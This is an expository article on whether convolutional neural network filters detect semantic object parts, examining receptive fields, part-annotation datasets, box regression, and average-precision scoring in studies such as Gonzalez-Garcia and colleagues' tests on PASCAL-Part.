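# Do the filters of convolutional neural networks detect object parts? Tests against part annotations

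## Filters, part annotations and the claim to be tested

A convolutional neural network analyses an image in a sequence of layers, each of which works on the output of the layer before. Developers train it on labelled images. For object recognition, the label usually names only the whole object, such as "car" or "cat". Training adjusts millions of numbers called weights. Many of these make up filters, which are small patterns that the network compares with every region of the image. When researchers collect the images to which one filter responds most strongly, those images often share something nameable, such as a dog's face, a wheel or a bird's legs. Such findings are the basis for the claim that these networks learn, without part labels, to detect semantic parts, meaning regions of an object that people recognise and name.

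Several recognition methods of the mid-2010s used a network's filters to build part detectors for birds or human actions. Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) list these methods in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* and point out that they all take for granted a link between convolutional layers and parts. Testing this assumption requires images in which people have marked the parts, and a rule for when a filter's response counts as detecting a part.

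### How a convolutional layer works

A colour image enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A filter in the first layer is a small block of weights, for example 11 by 11 positions on each of the three grids. At one place in the image, the network multiplies each weight by the pixel value under it, then adds up the products and a constant. The sum is large where the image patch resembles the pattern of the weights. The network then moves the filter by a fixed step, the stride, and repeats the calculation. The resulting grid of responses, one per position, is the filter's feature map for that image.

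In symbols, the response at row $r$ and column $c$ is

$$a_{r,c} = \max\Big(0,\; b + \sum_{k}\sum_{u,v} w_{k,u,v}\; x_{k,\,sr+u,\,sc+v}\Big)$$

where $x_k$ is the $k$-th input grid, $w$ holds the weights, $b$ is the constant and $s$ the stride. The outer maximum is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It turns every negative sum into zero, so a filter either responds to some degree or not at all. Many layers end with pooling, which keeps only the largest response in each small neighbourhood, typically three by three positions. Pooling shrinks the feature map, and it also makes the output less sensitive to small shifts of the pattern.

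A filter in the second layer does the same arithmetic, but its input grids are the feature maps of the first layer. Its weights therefore describe an arrangement of first-layer patterns. A third-layer filter describes an arrangement of second-layer patterns, and so on through the later layers. In the literature, "filter" and "unit" both mean one channel of a layer together with its ReLU.

Stacking also explains why deeper responses depend on larger regions of the image. The square region that can affect a response is called its receptive field. In AlexNet, the network behind much of the evidence on parts, a first-layer response has a receptive field of 11 by 11 pixels, and neighbouring responses come from patches 4 pixels apart. Pooling combines three neighbouring responses along each dimension, so the receptive field becomes 11 + 2 × 4 = 19 pixels wide, and the pooled responses are 8 pixels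 apart. A second-layer filter spans five of these, which makes its receptive field 19 + 4 × 8 = 51 pixels wide. After the pooling step that follows the fifth layer, the receptive field is 195 pixels wide, most of the width of the input.

These calculated widths are upper limits. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) measured how much of the receptive field actually influences a filter's response. They took the images with the strongest responses for a filter, covered a patch of 11 by 11 pixels at some 5,000 positions in each image, and recorded how much the response changed. After the first pooling step, the measured region was about 18 pixels wide, close to the calculated 19. After the last, it was about 70 pixels wide, compared with a calculated 195. A high response in an upper layer therefore shows roughly where its cause is in the image, but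 gives little information about the cause's size and none about its shape.

### Three networks and three training tasks

AlexNet won the 2012 competition on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled by object class, with an error rate of 16.4 per cent, compared with 26.1 per cent for the runner-up. It has five convolutional layers, with 96, 256, 384, 384 and 256 filters, followed by three fully connected layers whose responses no longer correspond to positions in the image. By the fifth layer, each feature map is a coarse grid of 13 by 13 responses.

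VGG-16 is deeper and has smaller filters, all 3 by 3. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) presented it in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* as one of a family of networks with up to 19 weight layers. These networks took first place in localisation and second in classification in that year's ImageNet competition. Thirteen of VGG-16's sixteen weight layers are convolutional, in five blocks, and each convolutional layer in the last two blocks has 512 filters.

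*Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2013) introduced R-CNN, a procedure that uses a network such as either of these to find objects. R-CNN takes candidate regions of an image, adds a little background around each, warps them to a fixed size and classifies each with the network.

The training task may affect which filters a network learns, and the studies of parts compare three tasks. In image classification, the network receives a whole photograph and one object label; the standard ImageNet set has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. In object detection, the training images also have a hand-drawn box around each object. The AlexNet that Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues examine most closely was trained first on ImageNet classification and then on the boxes of PASCAL VOC, a smaller set with 20 object classes. Because the R-CNN detector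 crops and warps every object to the same frame, a cow's head appears at a fairly consistent size and position, which should make it easier to learn. In scene recognition, the label names a kind of place, such as a kitchen or a beach. The Places database has about 2.4 million such images in 205 categories. Objects help identify a scene, but so do water and sky, so object parts probably matter less.

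### Where the claim came from

The pictures that made the idea popular appear in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013). Zeiler and Fergus trained a close relative of AlexNet and traced single responses back to pixels. For each one, they set every other response in the layer to zero and reversed the layers one at a time. They undid pooling by putting values back where the recorded maxima had come from, and undid each filter by applying its weights flipped. The result resembles a fragment of the original image that emphasizes the structures that drove the response. For a random subset of the filters in layers 2 to 5, they printed the reconstructions of the nine strongest responses across the ImageNet validation images, next to the matching image patches.

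Layer 2 showed corners and edges, and layer 3 showed textures such as mesh. In layer 4, one filter's nine patches showed dog faces and another's showed birds' legs. Layer 5 tended to show entire objects, such as keyboards and dogs. Image patches alone can be a misleading guide to what a filter detects. One layer-5 filter's nine patches had no obvious common subject, but the backward projection highlighted the grass behind the objects.

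The filters were a random subset, but the images shown for each one were selected. They are the nine patches that produced the filter's strongest responses in a validation set of 50,000 photographs. A filter whose top nine patches are all dog faces might respond almost as strongly to thousands of patches that contain no dog, and it might miss most dog faces. The display does not show how often either error occurs.

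Zeiler and Fergus ran one numerical test of parts, on five frontal photographs of dogs. They covered the same feature in each, say the left eye, and noted whether each number in a layer's output rose or fell. If the layer represents left eyes consistently, the pattern of rises and falls should be similar from dog to dog. At layer 5 the disagreement score was 0.067 for the right eye, 0.069 for the left eye and 0.079 for the nose, against 0.107 for randomly placed covers. At layer 7 the difference had nearly disappeared (0.068 to 0.069 for the parts, 0.073 for random covers). The test supports the view that layer 5 carries information about eyes and noses, but the sample is small, and because the test measured the output of a whole layer, it doesn't show whether any single filter carries that information.

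Later papers often cite Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, alongside this one. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues, for instance, name both as having suggested from a few images that semantic parts emerge. That description fits Zeiler and Fergus much better, because Simonyan and colleagues visualised the network's class scores, not individual filters. One of their techniques starts from a blank image and adjusts the pixels to make the score for a class, such as "goose", as high as possible, while penalising extreme pixel values. The other maps how much a small change in each pixel of a given photograph would alter the class score. They do remark that such a map may cover only the most discriminative part of an object, but this remark concerns the classifier's output, not part detectors inside the network.

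*What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), a review, calls subjective interpretation a major limitation of the visualisation approach, since the people who inspect the pictures usually also developed the method. Zhou and colleagues had already partly addressed this objection in 2014. They compared two AlexNet networks, one trained on ImageNet and one on Places, and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to interpret the filters. For each filter, a worker saw the 60 images with the strongest responses, cropped to the responsive region. The worker described a common theme in their own words, marked the images that did not fit it, and assigned the theme to one of six groups: simple elements and colours, textures and materials, regions and surfaces, object parts, objects, or scenes. To check workers' attention, Zhou and colleagues planted three images with strongly negative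 responses.

In each layer, about 60 per cent of the filters were given a theme that fitted more than 75 per cent of their images. Among these, the ImageNet network had more filters for object parts than the Places network, with a peak around the fourth convolutional layer. The paper's main finding was that the Places network had more filters for whole objects, even though its training labels named only scenes. In the last layer of the ImageNet network, 15 of the 256 filters responded to dogs, and several more responded to a dog's body or legs.

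This is far better evidence than an author's reading of nine patches, but it draws only on each filter's strongest responses. If 50 of a filter's top 60 images show legs, its strongest responses are a reliable sign of legs, but nobody has yet counted the legs it missed or its weaker responses to other things. Zhou and colleagues also question what counts as a part. The mouth, eyes and nose are the parts of a face that people have words for, but other pieces could be more useful for recognition, and many ways of dividing an object might serve a classifier equally well. A network without an "ear" filter could therefore still recognize objects by their parts, using parts that people don't have names for.

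### Two questions in one claim

"The filters detect parts" can mean that most nameable parts have a detector somewhere in the network, or that most filters are part detectors. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues test each claim with a separate experiment. In the first, they count how many annotated parts have a filter, or a set of filters, that detects them. In the second, they estimate what fraction of the filters respond systematically to any part.

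A network can have detectors for many different parts even if few of its filters detect parts. Suppose that 25 of the 256 filters in a layer, about one in ten, respond to parts. If all 25 respond to wheels, only one part has a detector. If each responds to a different part, 25 parts do. In both cases, about nine in ten filters do something else. A reader of any result in this area therefore needs to know whether it reports the share of filters that detect parts or the number of parts that have a detector.

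The two experiments also need different data. Counting the parts that filters detect requires the exact location of each part, so that a computer can compare every filter response with the annotations and calculate a score such as average precision, which falls with both missed parts and false alarms. This count cannot exceed the number of annotated parts. Counting the filters that detect parts requires a judgment on every filter, including those that respond to parts no annotator marked, such as car door handles, so Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues use human judges.

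### Measuring overlap

To decide whether a predicted region has found a part, most of this work uses intersection over union, or IoU. For two regions $A$ and $B$ it is the area they share divided by the area they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Intersection over union (IoU) runs from 0 for regions that do not overlap to 1 for identical ones. Suppose a wheel's true box is 40 pixels wide and 40 high (1,600 pixels in area), and the predicted box is 50 wide and 40 high (2,000 pixels). If the predicted box starts 10 pixels too far to the right, the two boxes share a strip 30 pixels wide, or 1,200 pixels. Together they cover 1,600 + 2,000 − 1,200 = 2,400 pixels, so the IoU is 1,200 / 2,400 = 0.5. If the predicted box moves another 10 pixels to the right, the shared area falls to 800, the combined area rises to 2,800, and the IoU drops to 0.29. Gonzalez-Garcia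 and colleagues accept detections with an IoU of at least 0.4, so the first box counts as a correct detection and the second as a false positive.

The ratio penalises wrong size as heavily as wrong position. A square 195 pixels wide, the full receptive field at the top of AlexNet, has an IoU of only 1,600 / 38,025, or 0.04, even if it is centred on the wheel and contains all of it. The same formula works for masks, which are regions of any shape, by counting pixels.

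### The annotations that serve as ground truth

The first of the two counts uses the PASCAL-Part dataset, which Chen, Mottaghi and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Detect What You Can* to build a better detector of animals. They drew a mask for each part on the images of PASCAL VOC 2010, but their experiments used only the boxes around heads, torsos and legs in six animal classes. The 0.4 threshold also comes from their work. During training, they treated a part as detected if some response overlapped its box by at least 40 per cent.

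The full label set is finer than anyone could expect a filter to match, and Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues simplified it before testing. They fitted a box to each mask. They dropped position from the labels, so the front-left and back-left wheels of a car both became "car wheel" but remained separate instances. They merged adjoining pieces of a larger part, such as the upper and lower arm. They removed parts whose average width and height were 15 pixels or less, such as a person's eyebrow, and parts with ten or fewer examples, such as the bicycle headlight, which had one. This left 105 parts in 16 object classes, with each pair of object and part counted separately, so cat head, cow head and horse head are three entries. The clean-up removes the smallest parts and the left-right distinctions, which makes the test easier to pass, in keeping with the researchers' stated aim of favouring emergence.

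PASCAL3D+, which covers vehicles and other rigid objects, instead marks keypoints, single positions such as a headlight or the corner of a windscreen, with roughly ten per object. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*, used six of its vehicle classes. They too merged left and right keypoints, treated a car's four wheels as one type, and discarded rare keypoints, which left seven types for cars and four for motorbikes. IoU does not apply to keypoints because a point has no area, so they counted a detection as correct if its centre fell close enough to the marked position, for example within 56 pixels, which is generous for an image whose shorter side is 224 pixels.

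Ten points leave most of a car unlabelled, so a filter that responds to a door panel would seem not to detect a part. Wang and colleagues therefore created ImageNetPart by having annotators draw boxes on about 10,000 images of the same vehicles. It has 35 parts for cars and 17 for aeroplanes. *Visual Concepts and Compositional Voting* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes a later version, VehicleSemanticPart, with 39 parts for cars, 31 for aeroplanes and between 10 and 20 for each of the other four classes. Each part in this version is a region of 100 by 100 pixels, and together the regions cover nearly every pixel of the object.

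This list uses the word "part" loosely. Some entries are wheels and headlights, but others read "front bumper and ground" or "oblique line from top left to bottom right, wind shield", and the same piece of a car can have different labels for different viewpoints. According to the 2015 paper, each label stands for one visual pattern. Filters respond to visual patterns, so a good score on this list is weaker evidence that they detect parts in the everyday sense than the same score on PASCAL-Part would be.

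In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), Zhou, Bau and colleagues use their Broden dataset to give each filter the label that its strong responses overlap best. The candidate labels include colours, textures, materials, objects and scenes as well as parts. The 234 part labels come from PASCAL-Part and ADE20K, a collection of annotated scenes. The compilers merged synonyms, ignored position words such as "left" and "front", and kept only labels with at least ten examples. If PASCAL-Part labels a pixel as a cat's left front leg, Broden labels it "cat", "leg" and, where the fur is black, "black".

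Newer datasets are larger, and their rules for parts differ too. *PartImageNet* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2021) annotates ImageNet photographs with one fixed part list for each of 11 broad groups. Every four-legged animal has a head, a body, feet and a tail, and horns count as head. *PACO* (Ramanathan, Kalia and colleagues, 2023) focuses on everyday objects in photographs and video frames. It uses a single mask for all the wheels of a car, so fitting a box to that mask, as Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues did with PASCAL-Part masks, would also take in much of the car's lower body. *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the dataset with the most classes, which covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes with 100 images each. Li, Liu and colleagues took part lists from the Wikidata knowledge base where it had them and otherwise asked volunteers which parts mattered for recognising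 the object. Nobody could divide a flatworm into parts, so the whole animal is labelled as one part. All the dataset's images come from the ImageNet training set, so a network trained on ImageNet has already processed them, though without part labels.

| Dataset | Object classes | Part classes | Images | Form of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-Part (2014) | 20 | 193 | 10,000 or 19,000, by different counts | about 363,500 masks |
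| PASCAL-Part as reduced in 2016 | 16 | 105 | training subset | boxes fitted to masks |
| PASCAL3D+, vehicles | 6 | about 10 keypoints per object | not stated | points |
| ImageNetPart (2015) | 6 | 35 for cars, 17 for aeroplanes | about 10,000 | boxes |
| VehicleSemanticPart (2017) | 6 | 133 in total | not stated | regions of 100 × 100 pixels |
| Broden (2017) | parts pooled across objects | 234 | about 854 per part label | masks |
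| PartImageNet (2021) | 158 | 609 | 24,095 | 111,960 masks |
| PACO (2023) | 75 | 456 | about 76,700 | about 641,000 masks |
| PartImageNet++ (2026) | 1,000 | about 3,310 | 100,000 | 406,364 masks |

Such rules can change whether a filter counts as a part detector, even when its behaviour stays the same. A filter that responds only to horns would overlap a small corner of each "head" mask in PartImageNet and score badly, but PartImageNet++ labels a ram's horns separately. The treatment of parts that several objects share matters even more. Broden uses one "leg" label for all objects. Ramanathan and colleagues separate dog legs from chair legs because they consider the two so different in appearance that they are practically independent classes. The 105 parts of Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues are also specific to an object class. A filter that responds only to horse legs can get a perfect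 score for a "horse leg" label, but under Broden's single label, every table leg and human leg it misses lowers its score.

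## From a filter's strongest responses to a predicted part box

PASCAL-Part records parts as regions of an image, whereas a filter produces a grid of numbers. To compare the two, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues convert each feature map into a list of boxes with scores. For a layer 5 filter of AlexNet and the part "cow head", the procedure runs as follows:

1. Crop a cow from a photograph along its annotated object box and warp it, as R-CNN does, to the network's input size of 227 by 227 pixels.
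2. Run the network and find every local maximum, or peak, in the filter's 13 by 13 feature map.
3. For each peak, draw a box on the crop that matches the peak's receptive field in position and size. This box is a stimulus detection, and its score is the height of the peak.
4. Move and resize the box with a formula learned for this filter and this part (box regression).
5. Remove duplicates by non-maximum suppression: keep the box with the highest score, delete the boxes that overlap it heavily, and repeat with those that remain.

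A surviving box counts as correct if its IoU with an annotated cow head is at least 0.4.

Step 2 has no threshold, so even a faint peak produces a box, though with a lower score than a strong peak. A threshold would need a separate value for each filter, because some filters have much larger responses than others. Average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends only on how the scores rank the boxes, so no threshold is needed. But even a filter that isn't selective will produce boxes in nearly every crop. If a peak must exceed its eight neighbours, a 13 by 13 map can contain up to 49 peaks.

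### The size of the uncorrected box

The arithmetic that gives layer 2 a receptive field 51 pixels wide extends to layer 5. For a layer with a window $k$ positions wide and a stride of $s$, the width $r$ of the receptive field and the distance $j$ between neighbouring responses, both in pixels, are

$$r_{\text{new}} = r_{\text{old}} + (k-1)\,j_{\text{old}}, \qquad j_{\text{new}} = s\, j_{\text{old}}$$

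AlexNet's layers give the following values, starting from single pixels ($r = j = 1$).

| Step | Window $k$ | Stride $s$ | Spacing $j$ (pixels) | Receptive field $r$ (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 11 | 4 | 4 | 11 |
| Pooling | 3 | 2 | 8 | 19 |
| Layer 2 | 5 | 1 | 8 | 51 |
| Pooling | 3 | 2 | 16 | 67 |
| Layer 3 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 99 |
| Layer 4 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 131 |
| Layer 5 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 163 |

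*Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?* (Long, Zhang and Darrell, 2014) lists the same widths for the five convolutional layers. A layer 5 stimulus detection is therefore a square of 163 by 163 pixels (26,569 pixels), just over half the area of the crop.

Such a box can match only a large part. The IoU of two regions is highest when one lies entirely inside the other, and it then equals the smaller area divided by the larger. To reach 0.4, a part inside the box needs an area of at least 0.4 × 26,569, or about 10,600 pixels. That is a fifth of the whole crop, equivalent to a square 103 pixels wide. An ear of 30 by 30 pixels has an IoU of 900 / 26,569, or 0.03, even if the filter responds to ears and nothing else. (Near the edge of the crop, some of the box lies outside the image. Trimming it there would lower the limit.)

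The box can also be in the wrong position. Layer 5 responses are 16 pixels apart, so the nearest box centre can be 8 pixels from the centre of the ear both horizontally and vertically. With that offset, even a box of exactly the right size would have an IoU of only 0.37. Layer 1 has the opposite size problem, because its box of 11 by 11 pixels is too small to reach an IoU of 0.4 with any part larger than about 300 pixels, roughly a square of 17 by 17.

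### Theoretical and effective receptive fields

Within the calculated field, some pixels affect the response far more than others. When two one-dimensional filters, each three positions wide, are stacked, the upper filter's response depends on five input positions. The middle position reaches that response by three routes, each of its neighbours by two, and each outermost position by one. If all the weights are equal, the five positions influence the response in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3 : 2 : 1, and adding more layers brings this profile closer to a bell curve.

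*Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) shows that influence approaches a Gaussian distribution, and that the region with substantial influence, called the effective receptive field, takes up only a fraction of the theoretical field. *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (2017) instead uses "effective receptive field" for the whole area that can influence a response, which other papers call the theoretical field.

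Long and colleagues demonstrated the difference on photographs. They divided an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and replaced each one with the patches whose layer responses were most similar, from a collection of at least a million. The tyres of a bicycle and the eyes and nose of a cat reappeared in the right places. The result would have been a jumble if the responses had reflected only what was present somewhere in a field 99 to 163 pixels wide.

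They also trained classifiers to recognise keypoints, such as a cat's left eye, and moved them pixel by pixel around the marked position. In many cases the strongest response was closer to the keypoint than the 16-pixel spacing would suggest. Both experiments used all the filters of a layer together, so they don't show how precisely a single filter locates anything.

Drawing the box at the effective size would help, but not enough. Using an occlusion test, Zhou and colleagues found a region about 70 pixels wide at the top of AlexNet. A square box of that width covers 4,900 pixels, so its IoU with the 30-pixel ear is at most 0.18. It could match parts with areas between about 2,000 and 12,000 pixels, but not the smallest parts or the largest torsos. It would also still be square, which suits a wheel better than a leg. Each pair of filter and part needs a box whose size and shape fit that part.

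### How box regression works

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues train one regressor for every combination of filter and part. For the 256 filters of layer 5 and 105 parts, that makes 26,880 regressors. Each receives eleven numbers about a peak $\alpha$ at column $c$ and row $r$ of the feature map:

$$\gamma(\alpha) = (c_x,\; c_y,\; a_{c-1,r-1},\; \ldots,\; a_{c+1,r+1})$$

Here $c_x$ and $c_y$ are the coordinates of the receptive field's centre in the crop. The other nine numbers are the peak's response and those of its eight neighbours. The neighbours' responses presumably help to locate the cause of the peak. If the response on the right is nearly as high as the peak, for example, the cause probably lies slightly to the right. The size of the receptive field is not an input because it is the same for every peak in a layer.

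Four linear formulas then give the centre, width and height of the predicted part box $G'$:

$$G'_x = c_x + w_x \cdot \gamma(\alpha), \qquad G'_y = c_y + w_y \cdot \gamma(\alpha)$$

$$G'_w = w_w \cdot \gamma(\alpha), \qquad G'_h = w_h \cdot \gamma(\alpha)$$

Each $w$ is a list of eleven weights, so a regressor has 44 in total. The first two formulas shift the centre of the box. The other two set a new width and height without using the old ones, so the regressor can shrink a layer 5 box to the size of an ear or enlarge a layer 1 box to the size of a torso.

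To learn the weights, the researchers pair peaks with annotated parts. A peak and a part box $G$ form a pair if the centre of the peak's receptive field lies inside $G$. Peaks outside every box of that part play no role in training. Each pair gives four targets, namely the two shifts $G_x - c_x$ and $G_y - c_y$ and the true width and height, $G_w$ and $G_h$. For each target $t$, the weights minimise a weighted sum of squared errors over all $K$ pairs:

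$$w = \arg\min_{w'} \sum_{k=1}^{K} a^k \big(t^k - w' \cdot \gamma(\alpha^k)\big)^2$$

The factor $a^k$ is the height of the peak, so an error at a peak of height 10 counts ten times as much as the same error at a peak of height 1. Strong responses therefore influence the fit more, and they are the most likely to reflect whatever the filter responds to.

When the researchers test a filter, they apply the regressor to all of its peaks, including those far from any instance of the part. A peak on the grass behind a cow therefore also produces a box the size and shape of a cow's head. If the filter often responds to grass, these false positives lower its score.

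### How much the correction changes

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues scored the layer 5 filters with and without regression, using the best single filter for each part. Regression raised the mean average precision (mAP) over the 105 parts from 6.1 to 19.0.

The uncorrected boxes detected only large parts, such as bird torsos, cow torsos and bottle bodies, as expected from the area calculation. With regression, the best filter reached an AP of 17.5 for cat ears, 16.7 for cow muzzles and 30.6 for people's hair. The researchers conclude that receptive fields alone cannot detect parts and that regression is necessary.

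More than two thirds of the final score therefore depends on a component outside the network, which the researchers fitted to part annotations on the same images they used for scoring. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues defend this by arguing that the filter still supplies the essential information. They are willing to call a filter a part detector if it responds systematically at the same position and scale relative to a part, even when its receptive field doesn't fit the part.

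This is clearly reasonable in some cases. Suppose a filter responds to the curve where a tyre meets the road. Its response always peaks at the bottom of a wheel, so we can locate the wheel from the response, and a fixed upward shift puts the box in the right place. Denying the filter credit because its receptive field isn't centred on the wheel would penalise it for the network's geometry.

The pairing rule also limits this leniency. A filter that always responds 20 pixels outside an ear would never form a training pair with that ear, even though the offset is consistent.

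The regressor poses a difficulty because it can do more than apply a fixed shift. It also receives the peak's position in the crop, and can use this to predict where the part is with little information from the filter.

### Predicting a part from its position in the crop

Every crop fits one object, so the same part tends to appear in about the same place. Suppose that a cow's torso is always centred 113 pixels from the left edge. The box must then shift by +48 pixels from a peak at 65 and by −48 pixels from a peak at 161. In both cases the shift is 113 − $c_x$. A regressor can learn this rule by giving $c_x$ a weight of −1, which cancels the $c_x$ in the formula for $G'_x$ and centres the box at 113 wherever the peak was.

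The published list of inputs has no constant term to supply the 113, so the other inputs would have to approximate it, and an approximation is good enough for a torso.

The same position error lowers the IoU much less for a large part than for a small one. If a torso measures 130 by 80 pixels and the predicted box has the same size but is 20 pixels off in both directions, they share 110 × 60 = 6,600 pixels of a combined area of 14,200. The IoU is 0.46, so the box counts as correct. For an ear of 30 by 30 pixels, the same error gives an IoU of 0.06. A predictor that relies only on position could therefore do well on torsos and bottle bodies while failing on ears.

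Non-maximum suppression would make such a predictor look even better. If the regressor places the boxes for all the peaks in a crop at nearly the same location, they overlap heavily and the procedure keeps only one. Peaks scattered over the whole animal would then produce one well-placed detection instead of dozens of false positives.

The layer 1 results suggest that something like this happens. A layer 1 filter responds to an edge or a patch of colour in an 11 by 11 pixel area. Even with the eight neighbouring responses, the regressor's input covers a region only 19 pixels wide, far too small to show where a torso begins and ends. Yet regression raises the best layer 1 AP from zero to 43.1 for cow torsos and from zero to 48.7 for horse torsos.

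| Part | Best layer 1 filter (AP) | Best layer 5 filter (AP) | Layer 1 as a share of layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle body | 73.0 | 81.0 | 90% |
| Horse torso | 48.7 | 65.2 | 75% |
| Cow torso | 43.1 | 65.2 | 66% |
| Cat head | 16.8 | 53.9 | 31% |
| Bicycle wheel | 14.2 | 57.1 | 25% |
| Person's hair | 3.9 | 30.6 | 13% |
| Person's head | 6.6 | 58.2 | 11% |
| Cat ear | 1.9 | 17.5 | 11% |
| Mean of 105 parts | 9.0 | 19.0 | 47% |

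Layer 1 filters, which respond to edges and colours, achieve a mean of 9.0 when regression corrects their boxes. By this measure, they detect parts better than the network's most complex convolutional filters, those in layer 5, which achieve 6.1 without regression.

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues attribute the torso scores in layer 1 to regression "enlarging" the small boxes appropriately. That explains the size of the boxes but not their position. An edge filter can have peaks anywhere along a cow's outline, so a fixed shift from each peak would scatter torso-sized boxes across the crop.

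A rough calculation suggests that a predictor using only position could match the AP for cow torsos and bottle bodies. The researchers test each part only on crops of its own object class, so almost every cow crop contains a torso. Suppose a predictor places one box per crop, each crop contains one instance of the part, and the predictor's scores are unrelated to whether its boxes are correct. If a share $p$ of the boxes is correct, precision stays at about $p$ until recall reaches $p$, so AP is about $p^2$. The box must then be correct in about 66 per cent of cow crops to reach an AP of 43.1, and in about 85 per cent of bottle crops to reach 73.0. Both rates are plausible for parts that fill much of the object, particularly the body of a bottle.

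Layer 1 scores reflect more than position, though, because an edge filter's peaks depend on the image and the researchers chose the best of 96 filters for each part. A bicycle wheel has a distinctive pattern of edges, which may account for some of its score of 14.2.

Position is a poor explanation for some of the high scores in the table. The AP for people's heads is 58.2 in layer 5 but only 6.6 in layer 1, although both layers use the same crops and the same form of regressor. Most of that difference must come from the responses of the layer 5 filter. So the high scores for heads, hair and wheels are much better evidence of part detectors than the equally high scores for torsos and bottle bodies.

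### What other experiments show about position

*Objects as context for detecting their semantic parts*, a later paper by the same researchers (Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari, 2017), confirms that a part's position within its object is informative. The researchers plotted all annotated part boxes within the boxes of their objects. Car wheels formed three clusters and people's heads formed one. The researchers describe the position of the cow torso as "very stable across all its instances", whereas the position of cat noses varied a good deal.

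They then trained a detector directly on part labels and added a module that predicts each part's location from the appearance of the whole object. This module raised mAP from 22.1 to 24.7, a modest gain from adding location to a detector that already uses the part's appearance. Every version they tested used appearance, so the results don't show how well location would do alone. The task was also harder, since the detector had to find the objects itself and reach an IoU above 0.5.

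Long and colleagues come closer to testing position alone. They cropped objects to their annotated boxes, looked for similar objects in other images, and copied the keypoints across to the same positions. A copied point counted as correct if it fell within a tenth of the longer side of the box, and 19.9 per cent did. Adjusting the positions by using layer 4 responses to match local image content raised accuracy to only 24.9 per cent.

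In another experiment, adding expected positions to a keypoint detector based on SIFT, a hand-designed description of local edges, raised its accuracy from 15.7 to 28.4 per cent. In both experiments, the similar images were chosen using the network's responses to the whole object, so the positions copied from them already reflected the object's pose. A regressor with access to a single filter has less information. Still, a large share of the accuracy in these tests came from knowing where a part usually is.

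### Controls that could separate the explanations

The most direct control is a position-only regressor, which would keep $c_x$ and $c_y$, replace the nine responses with a constant, and leave the rest of the procedure unchanged. The filter would still choose the peaks, so a stricter version would drop the filter and place the part's average box in every crop. For cow torsos, the filter would account for little of the layer 5 AP of 65.2 if the average box reached 60, and for most of it if the average box reached only 20.

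Another control would be to fit the same regressors to the filters of an AlexNet with random weights, again picking the best of 256 for each part. Random filters still respond to edges and contrast, so their scores would reflect position, crude image information, and the advantage of choosing the best of many filters. If the trained filters scored higher, the difference would be due to training.

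According to *On Optimizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks by Evolutionary Computing* (2018), effective receptive fields start small and grow during training. An untrained layer 5 filter would therefore respond to a smaller region than a trained one, which could put it at a disadvantage in the comparison for reasons unrelated to parts.

Shifting the crops would test the regressors directly. If a cow appears 30 pixels further left and the same regressor is used without refitting, a box that follows the filter's response should also move about 30 pixels left, while a box that depends on position in the crop should stay where it was.

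Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues report none of these controls in either paper, and neither do Long and colleagues. The 2016 study includes an AlexNet that started from random weights, but the researchers trained it on PASCAL VOC object boxes before testing its filters, so it can't serve as an untrained baseline.

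## Scoring filters and sets of filters as part detectors

For each pair of filter and part, the procedure above produces a list of boxes, ranked by the height of the peaks that produced them. A filter that detects the part well ranks its correct boxes near the top and misses few instances. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues combine both properties in a single number, average precision, and count how many of the 105 parts have an average precision above a minimum value.

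### Precision, recall and average precision

Take the first $n$ boxes in the list, and let $c(n)$ be the number of correct boxes among them. If the images contain $N$ annotated instances of the part, then

$$P(n) = \frac{c(n)}{n}, \qquad R(n) = \frac{c(n)}{N}$$

Precision, $P$, is the share of boxes that are correct, and recall, $R$, is the share of instances that have a correct box. A second box on the same instance counts as false. As more boxes from the list are included, recall never falls, but each false box lowers precision.

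Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Each correct box moves the curve $1/N$ to the right, so the area is

$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n\,:\,\text{box } n \text{ is correct}} P(n)$$

Suppose the images contain four annotated wheels. Filter A has correct boxes at ranks 1, 2 and 4, and filter B has them at ranks 2, 6 and 12. Neither finds the fourth wheel.

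| | Filter A: rank | Filter A: precision | Filter B: rank | Filter B: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First correct box | 1 | 1/1 = 1.00 | 2 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| Second correct box | 2 | 2/2 = 1.00 | 6 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| Third correct box | 4 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 12 | 3/12 = 0.25 |
| Fourth wheel | missed | 0 | missed | 0 |
| AP | | 2.75 / 4 = 0.69 | | 1.08 / 4 = 0.27 |

Both filters detect three of the four wheels, a recall of 75 per cent. Their AP differs because filter A has one false box ranked above its last correct one and filter B has nine. False boxes ranked below the last correct one do not affect AP, so filter A could produce a thousand more of them after rank 4 and still have an AP of 0.69.

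Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues apply two criteria. By the first, a part emerges if the best set of filters detects it with an AP above 30 per cent. The second, instance coverage, requires the set to find more than 50 per cent of the part's instances, however many false boxes it also produces. Filter A meets both criteria, while filter B meets only the second. A filter can also meet only the first. For example, if its two top-ranked detections are wheels and it misses the other three wheels, its AP and recall are both 40 per cent.

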